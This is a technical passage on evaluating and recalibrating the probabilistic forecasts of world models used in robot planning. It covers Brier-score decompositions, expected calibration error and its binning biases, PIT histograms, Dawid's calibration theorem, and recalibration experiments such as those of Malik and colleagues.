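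In a calibrated model, sharpness and resolution increase together, because the average forecast variance equals uncertainty minus resolution. For B, this is $0.24 - 0.04 = 0.200$. Malik and colleagues write a proper score as calibration plus sharpness plus a constant. For the Brier score, this is accurate only if "sharpness" is measured after the forecasts are recalibrated. C's average forecast variance is 0.069 before recalibration and 0.200 after.

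*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. For the corridor, this criterion rules out C and D, then ranks B above A. It does not rank miscalibrated models, however, and most trained networks are miscalibrated to some degree. A proper score ranks these, and its decomposition helps explain the ranking.

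### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. To draw one for a world model:

1. Choose an event, such as "the gripper drops the cup within two seconds", and collect cases that the engineers did not use for training. Record the model's forecast and the outcome for each.
2. Sort the cases into bins of similar forecasts, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
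3. For each bin, compute the average forecast and the share of cases in which the event happened.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal.
5. Mark the number of cases in each bin and an error bar for the observed share.

B's two points, at 20% and 60%, and A's single point, at 40%, lie on the diagonal. C's points are at (5%, 20%) and (90%, 60%), so the line joining them is flatter than the diagonal, the usual sign of overconfidence. D's points are at (30%, 20%) and (38%, 60%), and the line joining them is much steeper than the diagonal because D's forecasts differ too little.

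The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It averages the vertical distances to the diagonal, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{average forecast in } B_m\bigr|.$$

With a separate bin for each forecast value, ECE is 0 for A and B, $(0.15+0.30)/2 = 0.225$ for C and $(0.10+0.22)/2 = 0.16$ for D. The zero for A is correct, since A is calibrated, but it also means ECE alone cannot rank models.

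*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the formula for a different version of ECE, often used in classification papers. It compares the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its most likely outcome, with how often that outcome occurs. This can miss the errors that matter most to a planner. In the earlier example, the model forecast a collision probability of one in 10,000 when the true rate was one in 1,000. The most likely outcome is "no collision", and the ECE is only 0.0009. The version based on the collision probability itself gives the same figure, because both average absolute gaps. For rare dangers, the evaluator should look at the ratio of predicted to observed events, which here is one to ten.

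### Continuous states

For a continuous quantity such as position or speed, the evaluator checks where the observed value fell within the predicted distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) expresses this location as $F(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, where $F$ is the model's cumulative distribution function and $x$ is the observed value. Suppose a model predicts a gripper's stopping position as a normal distribution with mean 10 cm and standard deviation 1 cm. If the gripper stops at 11 cm, the PIT value is 0.84, because the model gave 84% probability to a position of 11 cm or less.

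If every predicted distribution is the true one, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator computes one value for each recorded transition, counts them in 10 or 20 equal bins and checks whether the histogram is flat. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape often indicates distributions that are too narrow, a hump indicates distributions that are too wide, and a slope indicates bias. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm for the gripper but the true value is 2 cm, about 41% of the PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%.

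Quantile calibration also uses PIT values. Malik and colleagues call a continuous model calibrated if, for every level $p$, the observed value falls at or below the model's $p$-quantile with probability $p$. For a set of levels $p_1,\dots,p_m$, they compute the share $\hat p_j$ of PIT values no greater than $p_j$ and add up the squared gaps $(\hat p_j-p_j)^2$. Plotting $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$ gives a reliability curve for continuous states.

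Two adjustments are often necessary. When outcomes are discrete or sensors round their readings, even a perfect model has an uneven histogram. B's forecast for a morning trip can give only two PIT values, 0.8 for a 4-minute trip and 1 for a 14-minute one. The evaluator can restore the even spread by replacing each 0.8 with a random number between 0 and 0.8, and each 1 with a random number between 0.8 and 1. When a model produces only samples, the evaluator can find the rank of the observed value among them. With 20 simulated futures there are 21 possible ranks, and for a calibrated model each should occur equally often.

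A flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which nature first drew a current state $\mu$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster used the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored $\mu$ and always gave the long-run distribution.
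- The unfocused forecaster mixed the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted by 1 in a random direction.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picked at random each time between a forecast that was too high, one that was too low and one that was too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
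| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. All of Hamill's forecasts were wrong, but their errors cancelled so closely that the cumulative share of PIT values stays within 0.0032 of the ideal. A world model could produce a similarly flat histogram if it overshoots on carpet, undershoots on tile and predicts too wide a distribution on wood. Here, the interval widths and the CRPS each distinguish the ideal forecaster from the others.

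Choosing the narrowest forecasts among those with flat PIT histograms can select a wrong model. Gneiting and colleagues also constructed pairs of forecasts that together pass the PIT criterion exactly, although their average variance is smaller than that of the true distributions. They conjecture that a sufficiently strict form of calibration would prevent this, but none of the criteria they study is strict enough on its own.

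### Many state dimensions

A robot's state may contain dozens of quantities, and a separate PIT histogram for each one doesn't test whether the model captures how they depend on each other. For example, the model discussed earlier treats a gripper and the cup it holds as independent, although they always move together. If each final position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the model gets both curves right, both histograms are flat despite this error.

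One remedy is to compute a single number from the whole state and check its calibration. The natural choice here is the difference between the cup's and gripper's positions, since the plan depends on whether the cup is still in the gripper. The model predicts a spread of about 1.4 cm for this difference, but the observed value is always zero, so the PIT values all equal 0.5.

A more general measure is the squared error weighted by the inverse of the predicted covariance matrix and divided by the number of dimensions. Haußmann and colleagues describe a measure of this form for physics. It should average about 1, with higher values when the stated uncertainty is too small and lower values when it is too large. In the cup example, the average is exactly 1 despite the fault, but the full distribution reveals it. About 25% of the weighted errors fall in the range that should contain the smallest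 10% under the model's predictions, and about 13% fall in the range that should contain the largest 10%.

Checking every combination is impossible when there are many quantities. With ten bins per quantity, three quantities make 1,000 cells and ten make ten billion. Testing 100 quantities separately at the 5% level also produces about five false alarms, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The evaluator has to choose a short list in advance, and the obvious candidates are the quantities that enter the planner's reward or safety limits.

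### How bins and small samples distort the error

With ten equal bins, both of D's forecasts, 30% and 38%, fall into the bin from 30% to 40%. The average forecast in that bin is 34% and the observed share is 40%, so the ECE is 0.06. It is this low because D's forecasts are 10 points too high in the morning and 22 points too low in the afternoon, and these errors partly cancel within one bin. With twenty bins, the two forecasts fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.16. Ten bins also give 0.16 if a forecast of exactly 30% belongs to the bin below.

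Coarse bins also distort Murphy's decomposition. With both forecasts in one bin, D appears to have a reliability of 0.0036 and no resolution. The three terms then add up to 0.244, but D's actual Brier score is 0.229. Siegert explains that the two differ because replacing forecasts with their bin average creates a new set of forecasts, and the formula decomposes the score of that new set.

Finer bins, by contrast, can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model might give 200 forecasts near 50%, sorted into ten bins of 20. The share of forecast events that occur in each bin varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 0.11. Its average absolute distance from 50% is 0.088. ECE averages these distances across bins, so deviations above and below 50% don't cancel, and the model's expected ECE is about 0.09. If the true rate were 45% throughout,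 an error of 5 points, the expected ECE would rise only to about 0.10.

The distortion shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per bin. With 2,000 forecasts it is about 0.028, and with 20,000 about 0.009. It is often large enough to matter in published comparisons. Turtel and colleagues reported calibration errors between 0.043 and 0.057 for their four better training rewards, using 965 questions and ten bins. With the same number of questions and bins, a perfectly calibrated model with a similar Brier score could be expected to show an error of up to roughly 0.03, so much of each reported figure may be sampling noise.

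In small samples, ECE can also be lower for the less informative of two calibrated models. On 100 fresh corridor trips, A's single forecast is compared with all 100 outcomes, giving an expected ECE of 0.036. Each of B's two forecasts is compared with only 50 outcomes, giving an expected ECE of 0.050. A developer who selected models by ECE would therefore tend to discard B, although it is equally well calibrated and more informative.

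In the extreme case where every forecast has its own bin, the observed share in each bin is 0 or 1, and the measured resolution reaches its maximum however uninformative the model is. Milder versions of this error affect any decomposition computed from a sample. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that such a decomposition gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

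### Corrected estimates and tests

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance is expected to produce. This is easiest for squared gaps. In a bin of $n$ independent cases with nearly equal forecasts, the expected value of $(o-p)^2$ is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of $o$. The evaluator can estimate that variance by $o(1-o)/(n-1)$ and subtract it:

$$\widehat{\text{gap}^2} = (o-p)^2-\frac{o(1-o)}{n-1}.$$

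For the 200 forecasts near 50%, the uncorrected squared gap averages 0.0125 and the corrected one averages zero. Individual corrected results can be negative, which is awkward to report but harmless. The correction removes the bias but not the noise, and the standard error of the corrected average over the ten bins is still about 0.006. That is the square of a 7.5-point gap, so 200 cases are still too few to measure a 5-point error.

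Kernel methods avoid bins by comparing pairs of cases and giving more weight to pairs with similar forecasts. This replaces bin edges with a smooth weighting, but someone must still choose the kernel's width. Haußmann and colleagues list kernel methods among the alternatives to ECE, which they criticize for being sensitive to bins and masking subtle failures. More broadly, they recommend combining calibration, coverage and bias tests with a proper score. This seems right for world models, since each measure, used alone, fails on a model in the examples above.

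A hypothesis test is enough if an evaluator only needs to know whether the data are compatible with perfect calibration. One simple statistic is the sum over bins of $n_k(o_k-p_k)^2/\bigl(p_k(1-p_k)\bigr)$. For a calibrated model it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and with two bins it exceeds 6.0 only 5% of the time. On the corridor log it is 73.7 for C and 12.7 for D, so the test rejects calibration for both. On the 50 mornings alone, D's value is 2.4, below the 5% limit of 3.8 for one bin, so D passes despite an error of 10 points.

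Passing a test is thus weak evidence of calibration unless the sample was large enough to expose an error that matters. For a uniform error of 5 points near 50%, a test with 200 cases in ten bins has only about a 12% chance of rejecting the model. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,600 cases, or about 780 if they all go into one bin. With a million cases, the test has the opposite problem. It will reject a model for an error of half a percentage point, which changes the expected travel time in the corridor by only three seconds.

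These sample sizes assume independent cases, but recorded transitions are often dependent. Two hundred consecutive steps of one robot run may all be affected by the same slippery floor. Gneiting and colleagues warn that complex dependence often hinders formal tests. Even for ideal forecasts made $k$ steps ahead, PIT values fewer than $k$ steps apart can be dependent. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole runs instead of single steps when computing error bars.

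### Why ranking is not calibration

Some evaluations report the rank correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This shows whether the model tends to be more accurate when it is more confident. It doesn't show whether the model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, because it uses only the order of the confidence values.

In the corridor, B's confidence is 80% in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, and C's is 95% and 90%. D favours "clear" both times, with 70% and 62%. All three are more confident and more accurate in the morning, so any rank correlation between confidence and accuracy across the two periods is the same for each. Their ECEs, however, are 0, 0.225 and 0.16. A is calibrated even though it has the same confidence in both periods, so its confidence cannot rank them.

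An extreme case is a forecaster who gives 60% to every event that happens and 40% to every event that doesn't. The forecaster ranks the events perfectly, but each probability is off by 40 points. A planner could use this ranking to decide when to ask a person for help, if someone has used data to choose a sensible threshold. To weigh a possible 10-minute delay against a trip that is sure to take 8 minutes, the planner needs the probability itself. This limits what researchers can conclude from the rank-based test they have applied to video models.

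### Calibration on average and within groups

A's forecast of 40% is right on average but wrong in both the morning and the afternoon. A also predicts the right average travel time through the corridor, 8 minutes, although the corridor takes 6 minutes in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. Malik and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated model gives the correct expectation of any function of the outcome when averaged over all cases.

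Group-wise calibration is stricter. For each group $g$ on a chosen list, such as mornings, wet floors or a particular action, and for each forecast value $p$, it requires

$$P(\text{event}\mid \text{forecast}=p,\ \text{case in } g)=p.$$

A fails this test with the groups "morning" and "afternoon", and B passes, but B might fail with other groups. Suppose blocked mornings come in runs because a delivery takes several days to clear. After a blocked morning, the next one is blocked 60% of the time, and after a clear morning, 10% of the time. The overall morning rate is still 20%, which matches B's forecast, but B fails if the mornings that follow a blocked one are tested as a separate group.

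The evaluator must define each group by information available before the outcome. Selecting trips because they turned out badly would make any model look overconfident. Grouping also makes the estimates noisier. Dividing the 100 corridor trips by weekday and time of day leaves ten in each group, so the observed share of blocked mornings has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. When states rarely repeat, no finite test can establish calibration for every individual state. Haußmann and colleagues note the same limit for prediction intervals, where coverage at each fixed input is typically unattainable without further assumptions.

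A reasonable list of groups for planning starts with the states the planner is likely to reach and the actions it is likely to choose, then adds those where a mistake would be serious. An average over the training log weights groups by how often the old policy visited them, and the new policy may visit them at very different rates.

### Why a model cannot detect its own miscalibration

A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for everything that might happen and updates them as outcomes arrive. The forecaster is coherent if these probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at the corresponding odds is certain to lose. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what a coherent forecaster must believe about his own calibration.

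Each day a forecaster gives a probability $\tilde Y_i$ for the next day's event and then learns the outcome $Y_i$, coded 0 or 1. An evaluator selects a test set of days by any rule that uses only what was known before each outcome. Dawid proved that, if the test set grows without limit, the difference between the share of events that happen and the average forecast on those days converges to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

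The proof needs little beyond the definition of a forecast. According to the forecaster, the error $Y_i-\tilde Y_i$ has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, since otherwise he would have given a different probability. Divide the error on the $n$th selected day by $n$ and add up the results. The running total has no expected drift, and its variance cannot exceed

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{2^2}+\tfrac1{3^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}.$$

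A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero.

The forecaster is therefore certain that he will prove calibrated on every test set of this kind. Dawid found this troubling. Suppose that over many days 80% of temperatures exceed the forecaster's median. Adjusting the next forecast seems sensible, but the forecaster has already taken the earlier results into account, so a further correction would contradict his own probabilities. Dawid concluded that forecasters should sometimes recalibrate even though doing so is incoherent.

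Dawid left open whether some distribution could correct itself well enough to be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. For any forecaster, he constructed a process in which the true probability depends on the forecast and never equals it. For example, it might rain 70% of the time after a forecast of 20%, and 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%. An adversary could also choose outcomes deterministically, by blocking the corridor exactly when the robot's forecast probability of a blockage is below 50%.

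In the same year, Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many possible sequences. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, strengthened this result by proving that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated are rare in a topological sense. But the forecaster assigns those sequences a total probability of one, so topological rarity doesn't imply low probability. Nor does anyone place the blockages in an ordinary building to make a robot's forecasts fail. The results rule out a guarantee of calibration in every environment, but they don't imply that calibration is rare in practice.

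Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less troubled by the theorem. He pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be wrong, so coherence is not evidence that beliefs agree with the world. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, later argued that Bayesian work needs both as guides.

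The paradox is milder still for a world model. Dawid noted that the paradox would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and modify it when its predictions conflict with reality. Engineers can treat a world model the same way without contradicting their own beliefs.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but many world models are frozen after training. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he regards them as independent. A robot that has seen 50 mornings and is unsure of the true rate does not regard future mornings as independent, because it would learn more about that rate from each one.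 It should expect its fixed 20% forecast to be off by about 6 points in either direction.

In either case, finding a fault requires evidence from outside the model. If an engineer used C to simulate many trips and then tested C on them, the corridor would be blocked on about 5% of the simulated mornings and 90% of the simulated afternoons. C would appear calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.069, but its score on the recorded trips is 0.256.

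## Recalibrating the model before it plans

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities by mapping them to observed frequencies, with the mapping fitted on held-out data. An engineer who finds model C overconfident doesn't have to train a new model, because replacing C's forecasts with the observed frequencies turns it into model B.

Malik and colleagues recommend recalibrating world models in general, because they hold that for planning it is "much better to be calibrated than sharp". A proper score combines calibration and sharpness, so two models can have the same score but differ in both. Planners choose actions by expected reward, and a calibrated model gets expectations right on average. An engineer can also recalibrate a model after training with little computation.

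### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

The case for recalibration owes much to a finding about image classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs from 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old one. Greater depth and width made calibration worse, as did weaker regularization (the penalties that discourage extreme parameter values).

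Guo and colleagues suggested a plausible cause but did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss, the log score, by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on the same images got worse.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer designs were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038).

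These networks all classify images, so we can't tell from the results whether a world model will be overconfident or underconfident. But the results do show that an engineer can't assume a model is overconfident and widen all its forecasts by default.

### Corrections for a yes-or-no event

Most corrections work on the logit of a forecast, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50% and grows without limit towards certainty. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the forecast with

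$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ to give the best log score on held-out cases and leaves the model unchanged. For C, the best slope is $a = 0.35$, which pulls its extreme forecasts towards the middle. For D, whose forecasts differ too little, the best slope is $a = 5.0$. With the right $b$, both models then forecast 20% and 60%, as B does.

Temperature scaling replaces $z$ with $z/T$, where the temperature $T$ is a single number. A temperature above 1 makes forecasts less confident. Scaling can't move a forecast across 50%, so it can't turn D's 38% for the afternoon into 60%. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the most likely one stays the most likely. Guo and colleagues count that as an advantage because the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

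Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never map to a lower probability. Among non-decreasing step functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50% equally often, and the event happens in 20%, 10% and 60% of those cases. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them, and the corrected forecasts are 15%, 15% and 60%.

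Here are the corrections applied to the corridor log, with morning and afternoon forecasts followed by the Brier score.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5%, 90% (0.256) | 30%, 38% (0.229) |
| Temperature scaling | 26%, 68% (0.205) | 32%, 39% (0.229) |
| Platt scaling | 20%, 60% (0.200) | 20%, 60% (0.200) |
| Isotonic regression | 20%, 60% (0.200) | 20%, 60% (0.200) |

The table omits A, which no relabelling can help, and B, which needs none.

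The corridor makes flexible methods look better than they are, because its two forecasts and exact frequencies leave nothing to overfit. On the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reached only 5.0%. Fitting a whole matrix to the logits raised it to 25.5%. They concluded that simple corrections work best. Hekler and colleagues, however, found that a variant of isotonic regression consistently beat temperature scaling on a standard image benchmark. Since all these corrections are quick to fit, it seems sensible to try several and compare their proper scores on data not used to fit any of them.

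### Recalibrating a whole distribution

For positions and speeds, a correction has to act on a continuous distribution. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, apply it to the cumulative distribution function $F$. They take the PIT values of the held-out cases and compute, for every level $p$,

$$\hat P(p) = \text{share of held-out cases with } F(\text{observed value}) \le p.$$

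They then fit a non-decreasing function $R$ to these shares, usually by isotonic regression, and use $R(F(y))$ in place of $F(y)$. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the correction relabels that point as the 80% quantile.

For example, a model might predict a gripper's stopping position with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, when the true standard deviation is 2 cm. The model's 95% quantile is then 11.6 cm, but the gripper stops below that point only 79% of the time. Recalibration moves the 95% quantile to 13.3 cm.

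Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small public datasets. It reduced the calibration error of a neural network on all eight and of a Bayesian linear model on six. Their guarantee requires enough independent cases from the same distribution as future cases. They also warn that forecasts become less sharp if the original intervals were too narrow.

A more serious objection is that recalibration can make almost any uncertainty estimates look calibrated. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) demonstrates this with a model that predicts the position of objects in images. Recalibration produced an almost perfect calibration curve even when random numbers replaced the model's uncertainties.

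A second gripper shows how this happens. Its true standard deviation is 1 cm on carpet and 3 cm on tile, and it spends half its time on each. The model swaps these values. After recalibration, its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time overall. But on carpet they extend 11.5 cm either side of the mean and contain practically every outcome, while on tile they extend 3.8 cm and contain only 80%. Correct intervals would extend 1.6 cm on carpet and 4.9 cm on tile. Using one function $R$ for all cases cannot fix this, because it corrects only the average over both floors. A proper score such as the CRPS would still penalize the swapped widths.

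*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) partly addresses the problem by also measuring how much predictive performance the model loses when it is recalibrated.

### The planning loop with a correction

Malik and colleagues add one fitting step to the usual cycle of learning and planning:

1. Split the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
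2. Fit the world model to the training set.
3. Run the fitted model on the calibration set and fit the correction $R$ to its forecasts and the observed outcomes.
4. Compose the two, so that every forecast passes through $R$ before it reaches the planner.
5. Plan with the corrected model, act, and record the new transitions.
6. Add them to the old data and return to step 1.

The split matters because a network's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data, so a correction fitted to them would be too weak. Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set for this reason, although they saw little overfitting in their own experiments and did not use one.

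It is important to repeat the fit because a correction suits only cases like those it was fitted to. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to ordinary photographs and applied it to heavily distorted ones. For one of the newer networks, the correction raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and 0.034 at the highest, compared with no correction.

### Three experiments

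Malik and colleagues first tried recalibration on contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. The program receives a list of features, picks one of several options and gets the reward for that option only. Their base method, LinUCB, predicts a bell curve for each option's reward and picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the predicted mean and standard deviation for a good option are both too low, the program may stop picking it. Each test used 2,000 examples, and the table gives the total reward averaged over ten trials.

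| Dataset | Without recalibration | With recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

The results fit this explanation. The synthetic rewards follow the linear formula that LinUCB assumes, so its forecasts should already be calibrated, and the correction made no real difference. The correction helped on real data, where the formula is wrong, though the gain on Mushroom is uncertain because the reported margins of about 150 to 165 either side overlap. Even on Census, where the reward nearly tripled, the program earned only half of what was possible. The correction repaired the probabilities, but the linear model still missed much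 of the information in the features.

The second experiment tested ordering of perishable stock for an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Malik and colleagues trained a neural network on records up to May 2016 to forecast sales of the 100 best-selling items over the next five days. A planner then simulated 5,000 random order sequences, averaged the results of each over 300 possible futures, and placed the first order of the best sequence. The researchers replayed the actual sales of June to August 2016 and counted one penalty point for each unit wasted and each unit of unmet demand.

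| | Recalibrated | Not recalibrated | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

The rule of thumb kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand. Malik and colleagues report a 14% gain from recalibration, but the totals in their table imply 18%. With the recalibrated model, the planner ordered more, which more than doubled waste but nearly halved unmet demand. Recalibration can raise forecasts that are too low and widen those that are too narrow, and these totals don't show how much each effect contributed.

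The recalibrated network had a smaller advantage in an earlier stock-ordering test by Kuleshov and colleagues, which covered one item in four stores. It earned \$61,690, compared with \$60,894 and \$60,082 for two other ways of estimating uncertainty. They did not report the profit of the same network without recalibration.

The third experiment used simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Malik and colleagues added a separate correction for each state quantity to the PETS ensemble and refitted the corrections after every trial. The recalibrated version came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 simulator steps, and they report that it needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method. It did at least as well as the uncorrected version on all three robot tasks. Their curves plot the highest reward obtained so far, averaged over ten trials, so they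 don't show whether performance later fell.

These results support recalibration, but they don't test the claim that calibration matters more than sharpness. Each experiment compares a model with a corrected version of itself, which should also have a better proper score. A fair test would compare models with the same score. In the corridor, a model that forecasts 5% for mornings and 84% for afternoons has a Brier score of 0.240, the same as model A. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it predicts 8 minutes for both routes at all times, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. With the miscalibrated model, the planner picks the faster route every time.

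### The distribution behind the theorem

The theoretical argument starts from a lemma about any model $Q(y\mid X)$ that forecasts an outcome $Y$ from an input $X$. If $Q$ is calibrated, then

$$P(Y=y)=\sum_p P\bigl(Y=y\mid Q(y\mid X)=p\bigr)\,P\bigl(Q(y\mid X)=p\bigr)=\sum_p p\,P\bigl(Q(y\mid X)=p\bigr)=\mathbb E_X\bigl[Q(y\mid X)\bigr].$$

The first step sorts the cases by forecast, and the second uses calibration to replace the observed frequency with $p$. Multiplying by any function $G(y)$ and summing over outcomes shows that the average of $G$ over the model's forecasts equals the true average of $G$ (Lemma 1).

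Theorem 1 extends this to planning. It states that the value of a policy under the true dynamics equals its value under any calibrated dynamics. The main text doesn't specify the distribution of cases for which the model must be calibrated, but the proof in the appendix does. It defines the distribution as

$$P(s,a,s') = \sigma_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,K(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $K$ is the environment's dynamics, $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation and $\sigma_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that this policy spends in state $s$ in the long run. The model must therefore be calibrated on the cases that the evaluated policy itself would produce.

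The printed proof mistakenly inserts the true values of the next states into the model's equation, where the model's own values belong. The result still holds after this is corrected. Under this form of calibration, if states start with the frequencies $\sigma_\pi$, one step of the model leaves those frequencies unchanged, just as one step of the real environment does. Both values then equal the policy's long-run average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. But these values are averages over states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right value from any particular starting state.

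The corridor example shows why the choice of distribution matters. The log covers corridor trips at both times of day, and A is calibrated on it. The table gives the average minutes per trip for each of the four fixed policies the planner could compare.

| Policy | True average | A's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor at both times | 8 | 8 |
| Long way at both times | 8 | 8 |
| Corridor in the morning, long way in the afternoon | 7 | 8 |
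| Long way in the morning, corridor in the afternoon | 9 | 8 |

A's prediction is correct for the policy that matches the log, as the theorem guarantees. A makes the same prediction for the best and worst policies, and is wrong about both. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Under the best policy, for example, the robot enters the corridor only in the morning, when A forecasts a 40% chance of blockage but the true rate is 20%, so A is not calibrated for that policy.

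The theorem is therefore much less useful for choosing a policy than for evaluating the one that produced the data. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* similarly argues that once action selection changes, a fixed world model's calibration depends on which distribution the evaluator uses to measure errors. The loop above collects data from each new plan, but if A's correction used only morning trips, it would change the forecast to 20% for both morning and afternoon, and the robot would enter the corridor in the afternoon.

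### Recalibration in recent planners

More recent work has tested a simpler correction, a multiplier on the predicted standard deviation. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a four-legged robot's world model, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks. During policy training, greater disagreement lowers the reward. The disagreement ranked errors well, but even one step ahead, only 16% of the real values fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution. Correcting this share required a multiplier of 6.6 for one step and 42 for 368 steps, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon.

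With multipliers fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth, coverage within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the target at every horizon. Coverage within two standard deviations was only 84% at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because large errors were too common for a bell curve and a multiplier can't change a forecast's shape, only its width. The released model may also have been trained on those episodes. For models not trained on the test episodes, the correction met the target in only 72 of 180 checks. Singh trained no policy, so the study doesn't show whether better-scaled uncertainty would have improved one.

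Some planning methods require a stronger property that is also called calibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the prediction error stays within a stated multiple of the model's standard deviation for every state and action at once. It notes that one-step predictions from neural networks can be recalibrated. But matching frequencies on average doesn't establish a bound for every state, as the example of the gripper on carpet and tile shows.

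Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, also need a region that contains the real next state for every state and action. They say that obtaining a model with theoretically guaranteed calibration is an open question, especially when conditions change, and use the predictions of an ensemble as a rough substitute. Their robot controllers had no safety violations in four simulated tasks, each with two to four state quantities, but Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee.

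Two other recent planners use held-out errors to set the size of a region around each prediction. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes only the region's shape from the network's uncertainty estimate, which it doesn't assume is calibrated. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) similarly sets the radius of a region around the predicted latent state. Both methods produce prediction sets instead of corrected probabilities.

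### Limits that Malik and colleagues acknowledge

Malik and colleagues warn that recalibration can produce calibrated but very wide forecasts when the original forecasts come from different families of distributions. For states with many quantities, they corrected each quantity separately, which was possible because their models treated the quantities as independent. They consider an exact correction computationally intractable for models that capture dependence. Separate corrections would also not fix the earlier fault with the gripper and the cup, because each position was already calibrated by itself.

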